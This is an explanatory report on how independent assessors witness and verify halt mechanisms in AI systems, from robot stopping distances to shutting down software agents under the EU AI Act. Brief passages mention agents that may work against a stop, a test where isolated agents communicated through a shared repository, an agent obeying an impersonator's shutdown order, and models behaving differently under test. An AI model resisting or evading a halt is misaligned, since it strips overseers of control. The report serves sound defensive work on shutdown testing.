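# Witnessed testing of safe halt mechanisms in AI systems: what it verifies and when it is feasible

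## What a safe halt is and what the rules require

A safe halt mechanism lets a person or an automatic safeguard stop an AI system and leave it in a harmless state. The idea comes from machine safety, where the most familiar example is the red emergency button. European law will soon require something like it for many AI systems that can affect people's health, safety or rights. In a witnessed test, an independent assessor watches someone use the mechanism under operating conditions, meaning the loads, speeds, connections and staffing the system has in actual use. The assessor, who may be an inspector, certifier, auditor or internal reviewer, has to know beforehand what would count as a successful stop, which is rarely obvious for an AI system.

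A guide to human oversight by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), uses a smart insulin pump as one of its two running examples. The system collects a patient's blood readings and proposes the next dose. A doctor approves or corrects the proposal, and the patient then loads the pump with that amount. If a sensor failed and the proposals were wrong, the doctor might want to stop the system. She could block the next proposal, stop the pump from delivering anything, or have the service shut down for all its patients. For someone whose body makes no insulin, a pump that delivers nothing becomes dangerous within hours, and shutting down the whole service spreads that danger to everyone. She would probably need a stop that ends the AI's proposals but continues treatment on a fixed dosing plan that a doctor set in advance.

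### Pausing, halting, switching off, withdrawing

People use "stop" for at least four different acts, including pausing, halting and switching off. Pausing suspends an activity that someone means to resume. Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop* that in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. OpenAI paused the internal uses of Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, while development continued. Halting brings the system to a safe state and keeps it there until someone deliberately restarts it. Switching off removes the power or kills the process, but does not guarantee what condition the system is left in.

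Withdrawing a service cuts off its users but does not necessarily halt anything downstream. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. After a withdrawal like this, a customer's program that was calling the model can keep running, and its last instructions may already have been sent.

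A safe state is a condition in which the system and whatever it controls pose no unacceptable risk. Often the system reaches it by continuing to operate in a fallback mode. A chemical reactor holds hot, pressurized material in mid-reaction, so cutting the power abruptly can cause the release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. On current trains, as Perez describes, a passenger alarm applies the brakes only at a platform. Between stations, the train keeps moving while the driver decides where to stop, because stopping with a smoky carriage in a tunnel is more dangerous than stopping at the next platform. A fallback that is safe for an hour, such as a hospital working from printed lists, may not be safe for a week.

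IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and the machine comes to rest uncontrolled. A category 1 stop slows the machine under control and cuts the power only once it is still. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on, so that motors can hold a position. Which category is safest depends on the hazard. A robot arm holding a heavy part overhead may need power to keep from dropping it, while an immediate cut may be right for a worker whose sleeve is caught in rollers. The speed of a stop also matters on escalators, whose ordinary halt is a gradual "glide stop" and whose emergency stop takes effect immediately and can itself injure riders.

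The categories apply to software only by analogy, but the analogy is useful. Killing an agent's process mid-task resembles category 0. Letting the agent complete or reverse its current transaction before revoking its access resembles category 1. Freezing it with its session and permissions intact resembles category 2, and leaves it with everything it needs to start again.

### The stop path

The stop path consists of the button or command, the signal, the software, the credentials and the actuators that turn a decision to stop into a safe state. For example, a robot arm might use an AI vision system to pick parts off a conveyor. When a worker presses the stop button, it opens an electrical circuit. A safety controller, separate from the vision software, detects the open circuit and commands the drives to brake, then cuts their power. Mechanical brakes clamp the joints, and the gripper keeps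 hold of the part. Any link in this path can fail, for instance if a contact welds shut, a brake wears, or an engineer reroutes the button through the computer that runs the AI.

Process plants have an automatic version, the safety instrumented system, in which sensors, logic and shutdown valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a threshold. These systems are commonly designed so that a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards that state. A broken wire then stops the plant instead of disabling the shutdown. Attackers can also target these systems. Perez cites the Triton malware of 2017, which was built to reprogram the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

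For a software agent, the path is longer and has more owners. An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a program, which turns some of that text into action. When a model "sends an email", it only outputs a request, and the program holding the email account sends the message. Perez concludes that output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect unless the program executes it. Perez also concludes that people can stop the program as they would other conventional software, for example by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection.

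Picture an agent that orders supplies for a hospital, and a purchasing manager who clicks "stop". Something outside the model has to check that she is entitled to give the order. The program then has to cease calling the model, complete or cancel the orders in progress, end any helper agents and scheduled jobs, and give up its credentials. Several firms may run parts of this chain. Perez lists six sites at which someone could impose a halt:

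| Where the halt acts | What it stops | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Access to a tool | A program that may retry, or find another route | Deployer |
| The program's server | The program | The chance of a restart elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Answers to requests | A running program, with tool calls under way | Model provider |
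| The computing hardware | Use of the processors | Chips already sold, since export controls govern buying and not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The local equipment | Effects elsewhere, and possibly corrupted logs | Utility or data centre |

Halting a system at any of the six places where someone can intervene does not recall a message, refund a payment or restore an altered record. Perez acknowledges that the list is incomplete. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated through a shared repository of software components, which was another place where someone could have intervened.

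Perez sorts stops into four paradigms according to where the difficulty lies. The first is the simple stop, as on an escalator, where the hazard is visible and anyone present may press the button. The second is the sequenced shutdown, as in a process plant, where trained operators shut down the plant in a set order. The third is the networked stop, as on a railway, where halting one train changes what is safe for the trains behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book therefore required the guard of a stalled train to go back at least three-quarters of a mile along the line, placing small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. The fourth is agentic AI, where control is split among several firms, none of them can stop the whole system, and the system may act against the stop.

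The scheme is better at describing difficulties than at classifying systems. Perez acknowledges that real cases combine features of several paradigms, and that the plant and the railway are hard in different ways. An AI system that runs a warehouse could easily present all four problems: a visible hazard at one robot, a load that must come down in order, traffic behind it, and a planning agent on a third party's servers.

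### Seven claims inside one requirement

The claim that people can safely halt a system combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence. The breakdown below is this report's own and does not come from any statute or standard.

1. Authority: only authorised people can trigger the halt.
2. Time: the halt takes effect within the time or distance that the hazard allows.
3. Completeness: everything the system started also stops.
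4. Safe state: the resulting condition is safe for people and for whatever the system controls.
5. Hold: the system stays stopped until someone deliberately restarts it.
6. Independence: the halt works even if the AI component fails or does not cooperate.
7. Human readiness: a person will notice the need for a halt and act in time.

A system can stop and then fail to stay stopped. In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut down the engine as railway instructions directed, which left nothing to supply the air brakes. The engineer had set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own. Just before one in the morning, the train began to roll, and the derailment and explosions killed 47 people. A test that ended when the train stopped would have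 missed this failure to hold.

People were not ready to use a stop button at Davis station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. According to Perez, the transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. The button was there both times, but two incidents cannot prove that the campaign made the difference.

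The requirement that a system stop only for authorized people conflicts with the other requirements for a safe halt. Perez reports a documented case in which an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told it to. That agent would score very well on a test of willingness to stop, even though the stranger had no authority over it. But under stricter rules on who may stop a system, the person nearest the danger may lack the right to act. Washington's transit authority once chose not to advertise the stop buttons on its escalators because it feared pranksters, and it put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider.

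### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act attaches its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include stand-alone systems in the fields listed in its Annex III, such as employment, education and law enforcement. They also include certain AI components of products covered by the safety laws listed in its Annex I, such as medical devices. The provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, share the duties.

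The European Commission's *Article 14* (official consolidated text as of 27 July 2026) covers human oversight. Paragraph 4(e) requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers can intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

Two qualifiers soften this requirement. Under paragraph 4, overseers are to be enabled only "as appropriate and proportionate", which applies to the stop as well as to everything else in the list. Under paragraph 3, the provider builds oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible". Neither reads like a plain exemption. Paragraph 3 also provides for measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, so on a natural reading, a provider who cannot build in a stop would still have to specify some other way to keep the system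 under oversight. But the wording leaves room for argument. For example, the provider of a tool that only drafts recommendations could argue that the option to ignore a draft is a sufficient stop.

Article 14 covers only part of the seven claims. It names the safe state. It partly covers human readiness by requiring that overseers understand the system's limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. It also mentions the people "to whom human oversight is assigned", which touches on authority. It sets no time limit and does not address completeness or hold. Independence appears only in a recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which refers to constraints that the system cannot override. Perez adds that the Act never defines a safe state and gives no public authority the power to use the stop.

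None of these requirements binds providers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays to technical standards and national assessment arrangements. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I.

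The Omnibus also moved machinery law, the field where stop buttons have their longest history, from Section A of Annex I to Section B. According to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, most of the Act's high-risk provisions therefore no longer apply directly to AI in machines. The Commission must instead add relevant health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation through later legal acts. Until it does, machinery law alone governs the arm at the conveyor on this point, and Article 14 applies only indirectly.

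### Who checks

For most stand-alone systems, the provider checks its own work. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at Germany's accreditation body, explains that the procedure for seven of the eight fields in Annex III is internal control, in which no outside body takes part. In the eighth field, biometrics, the provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the equivalent common specifications. Otherwise it must have its quality management system and technical documentation assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state.

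AI in products under Section A of Annex I follows the procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added. For the insulin pump, that is medical device law. The European Union's Omnibus states that a high-risk classification does not by itself require assessment by a notified body (an outside assessor), and that manufacturers may continue to rely on harmonised standards where the product law allows it.

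So a witnessed halt test will often happen because a customer, an insurer or the provider itself wants one. The Spanish guide's other example, a system that helps officials decide on social aid, could reach the market without anyone outside the company having seen its halt mechanism work.

### The draft standard and the guidance

Harmonised standards are therefore important, because a provider that follows one gains a legal presumption of conformity. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-3:2026, on human oversight. DIN published the German edition of the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry ran until 7 October.

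According to the contents list published by DIN, the draft covers several matters that Article 14 leaves open. One clause is headed "Reaction timeframe" and another "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The functions for the person in charge include "Disregard", "Override", "Reverse" and "Safe state transition". The headings show only the subjects, not the requirements, and the text may change before adoption. No heading mentions restart or hold, although a clause with another title could cover them.

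National guidance offers little in the meantime. AESIA's non-binding guide of December 2025 covers interruption in a few lines, which restate the need for a deactivation mechanism or procedure and refer the reader to a passage on levels of autonomy. That passage calls for a mechanism of "immediate deactivation" and a business continuity plan to restore whatever process the system supported. The last of the guide's thirty-two documentation items is a manual describing how the deployer interrupts the system.

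The AESIA guide does not cover how fast the stop should be, what state it should produce or how to test it. Immediate deactivation is also poorly suited to an insulin pump, unless the continuity plan is already running when someone presses the button. The lack of a test stands out because AESIA proposes one for a related problem. In its "forced error" mode, the system deliberately produces wrong outputs, in a test environment only, to check whether its overseers catch them.

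Outside Europe, the best-known text is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. Its item MANAGE 2.4 calls for mechanisms and assigned responsibilities for superseding, disengaging or deactivating systems that perform inconsistently with their intended use. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, including statutes, international codes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding requirements for stopping AI systems in seven. These are the EU AI Act, a Californian transparency law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

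Only three of the seven target a running system: the EU Act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law. The Korean act lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Vietnam's authorities may require a suspension after a serious incident. The Californian provision has a much narrower purpose. A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-made. The system keeps running for everyone else.

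Perez counted only instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. A company that puts an AI system in charge of a lift, a press or a train may face far stricter stopping duties under the laws for those machines than under any of the forty instruments.

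## How a witnessed halt test is run and what it verifies

### Where the practice comes from

Certifiers often go to the manufacturer because the product cannot be brought to them. The rules of IECEx (2026), the international certification system for equipment used in explosive atmospheres such as those in refineries, list the common reasons: the product may be too large to move, it may be part of an installation at the customer's site, or the manufacturer may already have the people and instruments to test it. The second reason fits AI systems well, because how far a warehouse robot rolls after a stop command depends on the warehouse floor, and whether a software agent stops completely depends on the accounts and schedulers of the company that uses it.

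In witness testing as IECEx defines it, the manufacturer's staff test their own equipment while a qualified person from the testing laboratory or certification body watches. IECEE, the sister scheme for general electrical equipment, once used the name "witnessed manufacturer testing" and now has different levels of witnessing. *Utilization of Customers' Testing Facilities* (2019), a draft revision of IECEE's rules, describes four stages. At Stage 1, the laboratory's staff do the testing at the manufacturer's premises. At Stage 2, the manufacturer's staff do the testing and the witness watches every test. At Stage 3, the witness watches selected parts of each test programme, and at Stage 4, only selected parts of selected programmes. A manufacturer becomes eligible for Stage 3 after completing five programmes at Stage 2 or spending two years in good standing at that stage.

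EESS's *IECEE CB test reports acceptance* (2023) sets the Australian electrical safety regulators' limit at Stage 2. A certifier may rely on tests that the laboratory ran itself or watched in full, but must refuse those it watched only in part. The regulators reason that certification should rest on results independent of the manufacturer's own. A supplier who does not want a certificate may still use partly witnessed reports, but faces regulatory action if the reports prove inadequate.

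Buyers of large machinery also witness tests. They watch the equipment perform at the supplier's works before delivery (a factory acceptance test) and again after installation, when it is connected to everything it will control (a site acceptance test). The site test is more informative for a halt mechanism, since parts of the stop path may not exist until then. *Guidelines on testing dp systems*, an undated industry text on equipment that holds ships in position, covers the factory test. The owner attends, and so does a surveyor from the ship's classification society (the body that sets technical rules for ships and inspects them) if the equipment needs its approval. The vendor is supposed to test everything beforehand to avoid wasting the witnesses' time. That is reasonable, but an assessor of a halt mechanism should ask for the log of those private runs, because a stop that worked once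 after four failures is weaker evidence than one that worked all five times.

Dynamically positioned ships offer the closest precedent for a halt test. They stay in place with computer-controlled thrusters instead of anchors, for example while drilling a well, so switching the thrusters off would set them adrift. *Guidelines for vessels and units with dynamic positioning (DP) systems* (2017), from the United Nations shipping agency, IMO, therefore call for back-up systems that can hold the ship in position until the crew has safely ended the work in progress. The guidelines also define a "worst-case failure", the single fault that most reduces the ship's ability to hold its position. Engineers look for it with a failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic list of how each part can fail and what would follow. Proving trials then check the analysis on the real ship. ABS, a classification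 society, also expects both the analysis and the trials.

A halt test is mainly meant to find what the IMO guidelines call a "hidden failure", one that nobody notices until the equipment has to work. A stop button with a welded contact, for example, looks and feels normal for years. For the more demanding classes of ship, the guidelines call for continuous monitoring of the thrusters' emergency-stop circuits, which can reveal a broken wire before anyone needs the button. Most AI systems have no comparable monitoring on their stop path, so a test may be the only time such a fault shows.

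### What the witness adds

A manufacturer could do all this alone, but a witness adds control over the set-up and the record. Under the IECEx rules, the witness prepares the test plan, checks the arrangement and the calibration of the instruments, and confirms that the sample represents normal production. The tester, the witness, and a separate reviewer sign the test record. These checks make it much harder for a manufacturer to test a specially prepared unit, or to run many stops and report only the best one.

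The test data may still need review after the witness signs. IECEx has manufacturers agree in advance that witnessing a test does not imply acceptance of the data if complex tests or unexpected results need further evaluation.

It is less clear how independent the witness must be. In an April 2020 note on ship trials, IMCA, the marine contractors' association, restated its definition of a witness as a qualified and experienced person "removed from the day to day operational control of the vessel". An engineer from the shipowner's head office could meet that definition. IECEx and IECEE want someone from outside the manufacturer, but the manufacturer normally pays the laboratory. Independence is fairly concrete for a halt test, where the witness must be free to choose an awkward moment for the stop and to record a failure.

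### Agreeing on what counts as a pass

The parties should write down the criteria for success before anyone has seen a result. CEN's *Guidelines for the development and use of safety testing procedures* (CWA 17835, 2022) contain a useful template. The document is a workshop agreement on robots that work close to people, not an official European standard, and it covers only mechanical hazards. A protocol based on this template names the hazard, the quantity to measure, its limit (taken from the risk assessment), the conditions that could change the result, the instruments, the steps, and a form for the report.

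CEN's own worked example shows how easily a pass criterion can be misstated. A mobile robot drives towards a dummy and must stop at least a minimum distance short of it. But in the passage on data analysis, the test succeeds if the largest measured distance does not exceed that minimum, so a robot that hit the dummy would pass. The document states the rule correctly elsewhere. An assessor would do well to check that the written criterion rejects an obvious failure.

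Standards often do not set the limit a machine must meet. ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2022), a draft on verifying autonomous farm machines, gives principles and leaves the detailed requirements to standards for particular machines or to the manufacturer's risk assessment. When the manufacturer sets the limit, the assessor has to check the reasoning behind it as well as whether the machine meets it.

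A hypothetical warehouse robot carries crates at 2 m/s. Its risk assessment allows it to travel up to 2.2 m after someone presses the stop button before it comes to a standstill. The other criteria might be that the crates stay on the deck, that the robot does not creep down the loading ramp during the next eight hours, that only a supervisor's key can restart it, and that the button still works when the navigation computer has frozen.

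### Checking that it is the same system

The assessor then confirms that the system under test is the one people use or are about to use. CEN asks the tester to configure the robot exactly as it will run, with its full program, payload and safety functions, and to switch it on an hour before the test to warm up.

To check that the software being tested is the version in service, the assessor can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in a file changes, for the control program, the model and the settings. These hashes should match those of the version in service. Reading a version number off a screen is not enough. The settings matter as much as the program, because a braking ramp, a speed limit, an agent's list of permitted tools or a model's standing instructions can all alter how a stop goes. Someone can change any of these in a minute, so it is worth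 computing the hashes again at the end of the day.

If the model runs on the provider's servers, the assessor usually cannot fingerprint it, so the test record relies on the provider to report which version answered. This is a significant weakness if the halt depends on the model's behaviour, but a minor one if the stop path bypasses the model.

### Setting the load and the floor

Even a carefully witnessed test can mislead if the conditions are too kind. The warehouse robot needs 0.3 seconds to react to the button and then brakes at a steady rate. Its stopping distance is the speed times the reaction time, plus the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

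distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

On a dry floor, the robot brakes at 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.6 m before the brakes act and 1.33 m while braking, for a total of 1.93 m, and passes with 27 cm to spare. On a wet floor, with the same button, wiring and software, it brakes at only 1.0 m/s². Braking then takes 2.0 m and the total is 2.6 m, which exceeds the limit by 40 cm, a failure that a test run only on a dry floor would miss.

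The robot needs at least 1.25 m/s² of braking to meet the limit, so the assessor can look for any floor on its route where it brakes less sharply. A floor that is only damp might be fine. Braking as weak as 1.0 m/s² suggests soap or oil on the floor, or a robot that brakes only some of its wheels.

Load can have the same effect when the brakes, rather than tyre grip, limit deceleration. Suppose the robot weighs 200 kg, carries 300 kg, and has brakes that deliver 750 newtons, which gives the 1.5 m/s² above. CEN's example tests at 110% of the actual payload, a practice taken from the standard for driverless trucks. With 330 kg on board, the same brakes stop the robot in 2.01 m, which still passes. With a double load of 600 kg, it needs 2.73 m. The "worst credible" condition is roughly the worst one that the site does not reliably prevent, so a double load belongs in the test if nothing reliably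 prevents a hurried worker from stacking one.

A worker may also be walking towards the robot, so CEN suggests adding 1.6 m for every second of the overall stopping time. The robot takes 1.63 seconds to stop on the dry floor and 2.3 seconds on the wet one, so this allowance grows from 2.6 m to 3.7 m.

ARRNet's *Safety* (2025), a University of Lincoln procedure for testing how small and medium-sized farm robots respond to obstacles, is a real example of the dry-floor problem. The robot drives along a path 10 to 20 m long, typically at 0.5 to 1.0 m/s, and meets a dummy, a trolley or a box. Testers repeat each trial at least five times. To pass, the robot must react within 0.5 seconds of detecting the obstacle and stop or swerve with at least 300 mm of clearance, without a collision.

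The procedure specifies firm, dry ground with a coefficient of friction between 0.6 and 1.0. At 0.6, a robot that brakes all its wheels could slow at nearly 6 m/s² before skidding. A robot like the one in the warehouse, which is set to slow at only 1.5 m/s², would stay far below that limit, so the test would not reveal its trouble on slippery ground. Uniform ground makes trials easier to compare, which is why ARRNet specifies consistent conditions. A halt test for a particular site has a different aim and should include the site's slippery spots, such as puddles.

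The Lincoln procedure has two other limitations as a halt test. It covers stops triggered by an obstacle, so it does not test whether a person's command stops the robot. It also measures reaction time from the moment of detection, so a robot that detects the obstacle late can still have a short reaction time. Only the clearance figure would reveal the late detection.

Combining test conditions also multiplies the number of stops. Two loads, two floors and three manoeuvres (straight, turning, reversing) make twelve cases, and CEN's minimum of three runs per case brings the total to thirty-six stops. Three runs can expose a gross fault, but assessing reliability takes far more. Many assessors will have to choose which cases to run, and full speed with full load on the worst floor is the natural one to start with.

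For a software agent, the assessor should test the halt while the agent is at its peak workload, with as many helper agents running as it would ever have. The halt command may share a queue with ordinary messages, so a stop that takes one second when traffic is light might take a minute at the busiest hour.

### Breaking something first

The ship trials suggest also testing the halt when some part has already failed. CEN includes a similar condition in its second worked example, a robot arm that guides a patient's limb, where the tests may need repeating with a single fault present, such as invalid sensor data or a failed actuator.

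For the warehouse robot, the obvious fault to introduce is a frozen navigation computer. If the operator presses the button and the robot still stops within its limit, at least this failure of the AI component does not disable the halt. If the robot doesn't stop, the button's signal has been going through the computer it is meant to override. The testers need a second, independent way to stop the robot before they try this.

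To test a halt mechanism for an AI agent, the assessor can suspend the agent's process so that it cannot respond, and then have the operator issue the halt. A mechanism that relies on the agent to wind up its own work when asked will fail immediately. Such a mechanism also raises the question of whether a model behaves the same way in a test as it does at other times, and experiments on agents provide more direct evidence on this than a witnessed test can.

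### Pressing the button and timing the stop

The ordinary operator should trigger the halt from the usual place with the usual login. The provider's engineer is a poor substitute because she knows where to find the command and has probably used it recently.

The assessor chooses the moment of the halt, because most providers would choose an easy one, such as when the robot is on a straight aisle or the agent is between tasks. Halting is harder in the middle of a task, such as when the robot is turning with a full load or the agent has reserved stock but not yet paid for it. To avoid bias, the assessor can list a dozen of these harder moments and draw one at random on the day.

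To time the halt, the assessor needs instruments that the provider does not control. The robot's own log records when its computer received the signal, which may be later than when the button was pressed. A camera that films the button, the robot and a marked floor in one frame avoids this problem. The robot moves 2 cm between frames at 100 frames per second, and about 8 cm at the 25 frames per second of an ordinary video. ARRNet treats external video as optional, but testers who skip it have only the robot's log for timing.

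The pass criterion should account for measurement error. CEN gives a laser meter with an error below 5% as an example of a suitable instrument. If the meter reads 2.15 m and is out by 5%, the true distance could be about 2.26 m, which would fail a limit of 2.2 m. The parties should agree before the test how to treat readings that are within the limit but could exceed it once error is included. In a safety test, these should count as failures.

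### Checking the end state and trying to restart

Once everything has stopped moving, the assessor checks each item of the agreed safe state, such as whether the crates are still on the deck and whether someone could free a person pinned against a rack. If the system falls back to another mode, the assessor checks that the fallback is actually running. For the insulin pump, which falls back to a fixed dosing plan, the assessor also checks that the plan belongs to the right patient.

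The check has to last longer than the slowest process that could undo the stop, such as the gradual loss of brake pressure at Lac-Mégantic. Few assessors can stay beside a robot for eight hours, but IECEx has a workable rule for other kinds of long tests. The witness attends the start and the end, the manufacturer monitors conditions continuously in between, and the laboratory reviews the monitoring record. The same arrangement would suit a test of whether a system stays stopped overnight.

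Next the assessor tries to restart the system without authority. An ordinary operator presses "start", releases the latched stop button, or switches the power off and on. The warehouse robot should not move after any of these until the supervisor has used her key. Software agents carry a further risk because many cloud platforms restart any program that stops unexpectedly. Such a platform can treat an emergency stop that kills the process as a crash and start a new copy of the agent within seconds.

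The assessor should also try the halt command from an account that isn't authorized to use it. If anyone is allowed to press the physical button beside a moving machine, the criteria should include that permission.

All of this goes into the record, including aborted runs and failures. CEN's report form has spaces for the control software, payload, speed, floor type, slope, light level, instrument accuracy and the result of each run. The record of a halt test would also include the fingerprints of the software, the names of those who knew about the test, and every attempt to restart. If the robot fails, CEN recommends changing the program, such as by lowering the speed, and starting the test again. At 1.8 m/s the warehouse robot stops in 2.16 m on the wet floor and passes. CEN treats the successful test settings as a change to the real operating parameters, so the lower speed must also apply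 in daily work.

### Confirming that a software agent has stopped

Observers can see that a robot has stopped moving, but a message that an AI agent has stopped shows at most that one program has ended, and even that may be wrong. Lu (2026), of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offers two design patterns for this problem in *Safe AI Evaluation*. Lu wrote them for the environments in which developers test powerful models, but the difficulties are much the same for an agent working in a company, where it may have more outside connections.

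The first pattern is coordinated shutdown. The environment keeps a record of all the work each agent starts or delegates, along with its scheduled tasks and the permissions they use. When someone orders a stop, a shutdown controller works through the record, cancelling running and waiting tasks, disabling schedules and revoking access. It also has to disable saved instructions and altered settings that could start the work again. The agents must not be able to edit the record or the controller.

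The order of these steps matters. Lu gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Stopping the agent would trigger the task, so the controller must disable the task first. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

The second pattern is an independent verifier, which checks after the shutdown whether the work has ended by looking for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Neither the agents nor the software that carried out the shutdown may alter the verifier's criteria or records. Lu points out that this checking can be much easier than the agent's own work, because the verifier can tell whether a process is running without understanding what the agent was trying to do. In an emergency, verification must not delay the stop.

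An assessor could use both patterns on the hospital's purchasing agent, and make the test sharper by planting known work. Before the halt, the provider's staff have the agent start a long price comparison, hand a task to a helper agent, schedule an order for two in the morning, and set up a reminder that goes out if the agent is silent for ten minutes. The orders go to a dummy supplier. Then the purchasing manager clicks "stop", and the assessor looks for survivors:

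| What could survive the halt | Where the assessor looks | What counts as clear |
|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Process lists on every server open to the agent | The price comparison and any copies of it have ended |
| Delegated and scheduled jobs | Job queues, schedulers and the helper agent's task list | No job remains, and two o'clock passes without an order |
| Credentials | The system that issues logins and keys, then a harmless request with each old key | Every request fails |
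| Tasks that start when the agent goes silent | Watchdog and alert settings | The trigger is off, and well over ten minutes pass without new activity |

The assessor should try the old keys, because some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after an administrator has closed the account. The assessor should also watch for activity using systems and records that the agent can't control: the mail server, the firewall and the dummy supplier's order book. An email that goes out after the halt is strong evidence that the halt did not fully work.

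The planted jobs also test the record. If the verifier finds a process missing from the record, the controller missed it and would miss it again in a real emergency. Lu notes that an incomplete record may also force the controller to interrupt unrelated work when it cannot identify which tasks belong to the agent. In a hospital, that could mean stopping orders from other departments.

Lu states that a successful verification confirms only the conditions that someone checked. The planted jobs cover only the kinds of work that the assessor thought of. The controller and the verifier can both miss a task on a forgotten cloud account, or one that the agent set up without leaving an entry. The assessor should also count the messages and orders sent between the click and the last action, which are in effect the software agent's stopping distance because a halt does not recall them.

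### Testing the operator

An operator who knows that a test is about to start stands near the button and watches the robot. The test shows that she can reach the control and knows how to use it, but not that she would notice trouble during ordinary work. Noticing can take longer than all the other steps in stopping the robot combined. If the robot is moving at 2 m/s and she needs 1.5 seconds to see the danger and press the button, it travels 3 m before she presses. Its dry-floor stop of 1.93 m then brings the total to 4.93 m from the moment the danger became visible.

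The assessor needs to time how long the operator takes to press the stop control after the first visible sign of a hazard, and how long the system then takes to reach the safe state. To make the first measurement meaningful, the assessor should stage the sign and let the operator decide whether and when to press. For example, a dummy on a trolley might slide into the aisle during a normal shift. The staff know that a test will happen some time that month, but only the shift supervisor and a colleague with a second stop control know when. The result still describes one person on one day, but it represents that person's usual attention more fairly than a test at a known time would.

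Many AI systems fail by giving bad advice, with no visible physical sign. One way to test these systems is the forced-error mode that AESIA proposes. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot it, mark it as wrong and enter the right dose. In the other example, an official has to catch a proposed amount of social aid that does not fit the family's income. The deployer runs these exercises before release and again as training, and analyses the responses. It never runs them in live use, because a deliberate error could lead to a real one.

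The mode needs some adaptation for a halt test. AESIA designed it to counter over-reliance, so the right response is to correct a single output. A halt test needs errors that no single correction can fix. For example, the system's proposals might be too high for six patients in a row, which would point to a fault in the system and should prompt the doctor to stop it. An assessor would look at whether she does and, if so, at which patient.

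Restricting the tests to test environments also makes operators more attentive than usual, because they know they are using a training system. Mixing a few errors into hundreds of replayed genuine cases would bring their attention closer to its everyday level, but they still wouldn't face the phone calls and waiting patients of normal work. The results will therefore probably overstate how well operators catch errors in practice. If a doctor misses the errors even under these conditions, that is a serious warning, but catching them all is weaker evidence that the doctor would do so at work.

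### What one success shows

A single failure under fair conditions is enough to show that the mechanism does not meet its requirement. A single success has a narrower meaning, and how narrow depends on the claim:

| Claim | What one witnessed success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The operator could trigger the halt, and the unauthorised accounts in the test could not | Stolen logins and impersonation |
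| Time | The halt met its limit at that speed, with that load, on that floor | Worse conditions, wear, and variation between runs |
| Completeness | The work that the assessor knew about ended | Work that nobody listed, and effects already outside the system |
| Safe state | The agreed conditions held after that stop | Stops from other starting points, and whether the parties agreed on the right conditions |
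| Hold | The system stayed stopped during the watch and resisted the restarts in the test | Slower changes, later maintenance, and restart routes that nobody tried |
| Independence | The halt worked despite the fault that the assessor caused | Other faults, and a model that works against the stop |
| Human readiness | An unwarned operator noticed and acted once; a warned one could use the control | Other people, night shifts, and long periods without an alarm |

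The evidence is most direct for time, because the assessor measures the quantity that the requirement limits. It is weakest for completeness and independence, where a pass depends on which jobs the assessor thinks to plant and which faults they think to cause. CEN limits its own tests in a similar way. They check whether a safety function, as configured, suits the application, but they do not measure its dependability, which is a matter for the manufacturer's engineering evidence.

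A passed halt test also becomes out of date. Dynamically positioned ships repeat their trials every year. IMCA issued its 2020 note because some operators were spreading the programme over five years by testing a fixed share each year, which its guidance does not allow. Only certain components, whose failures the original proving trials have already covered, may be left untested for up to five years. IECEE requires a witness again when a product has new features, including software, that affect compliance, even if the manufacturer has earned the lightest supervision. Lu also calls for a new check after any change to the relevant configuration. Under such a rule, a provider that updates its model every few weeks would need new halt tests almost continuously, unless it could show that the stop path does not run through the part that changed.

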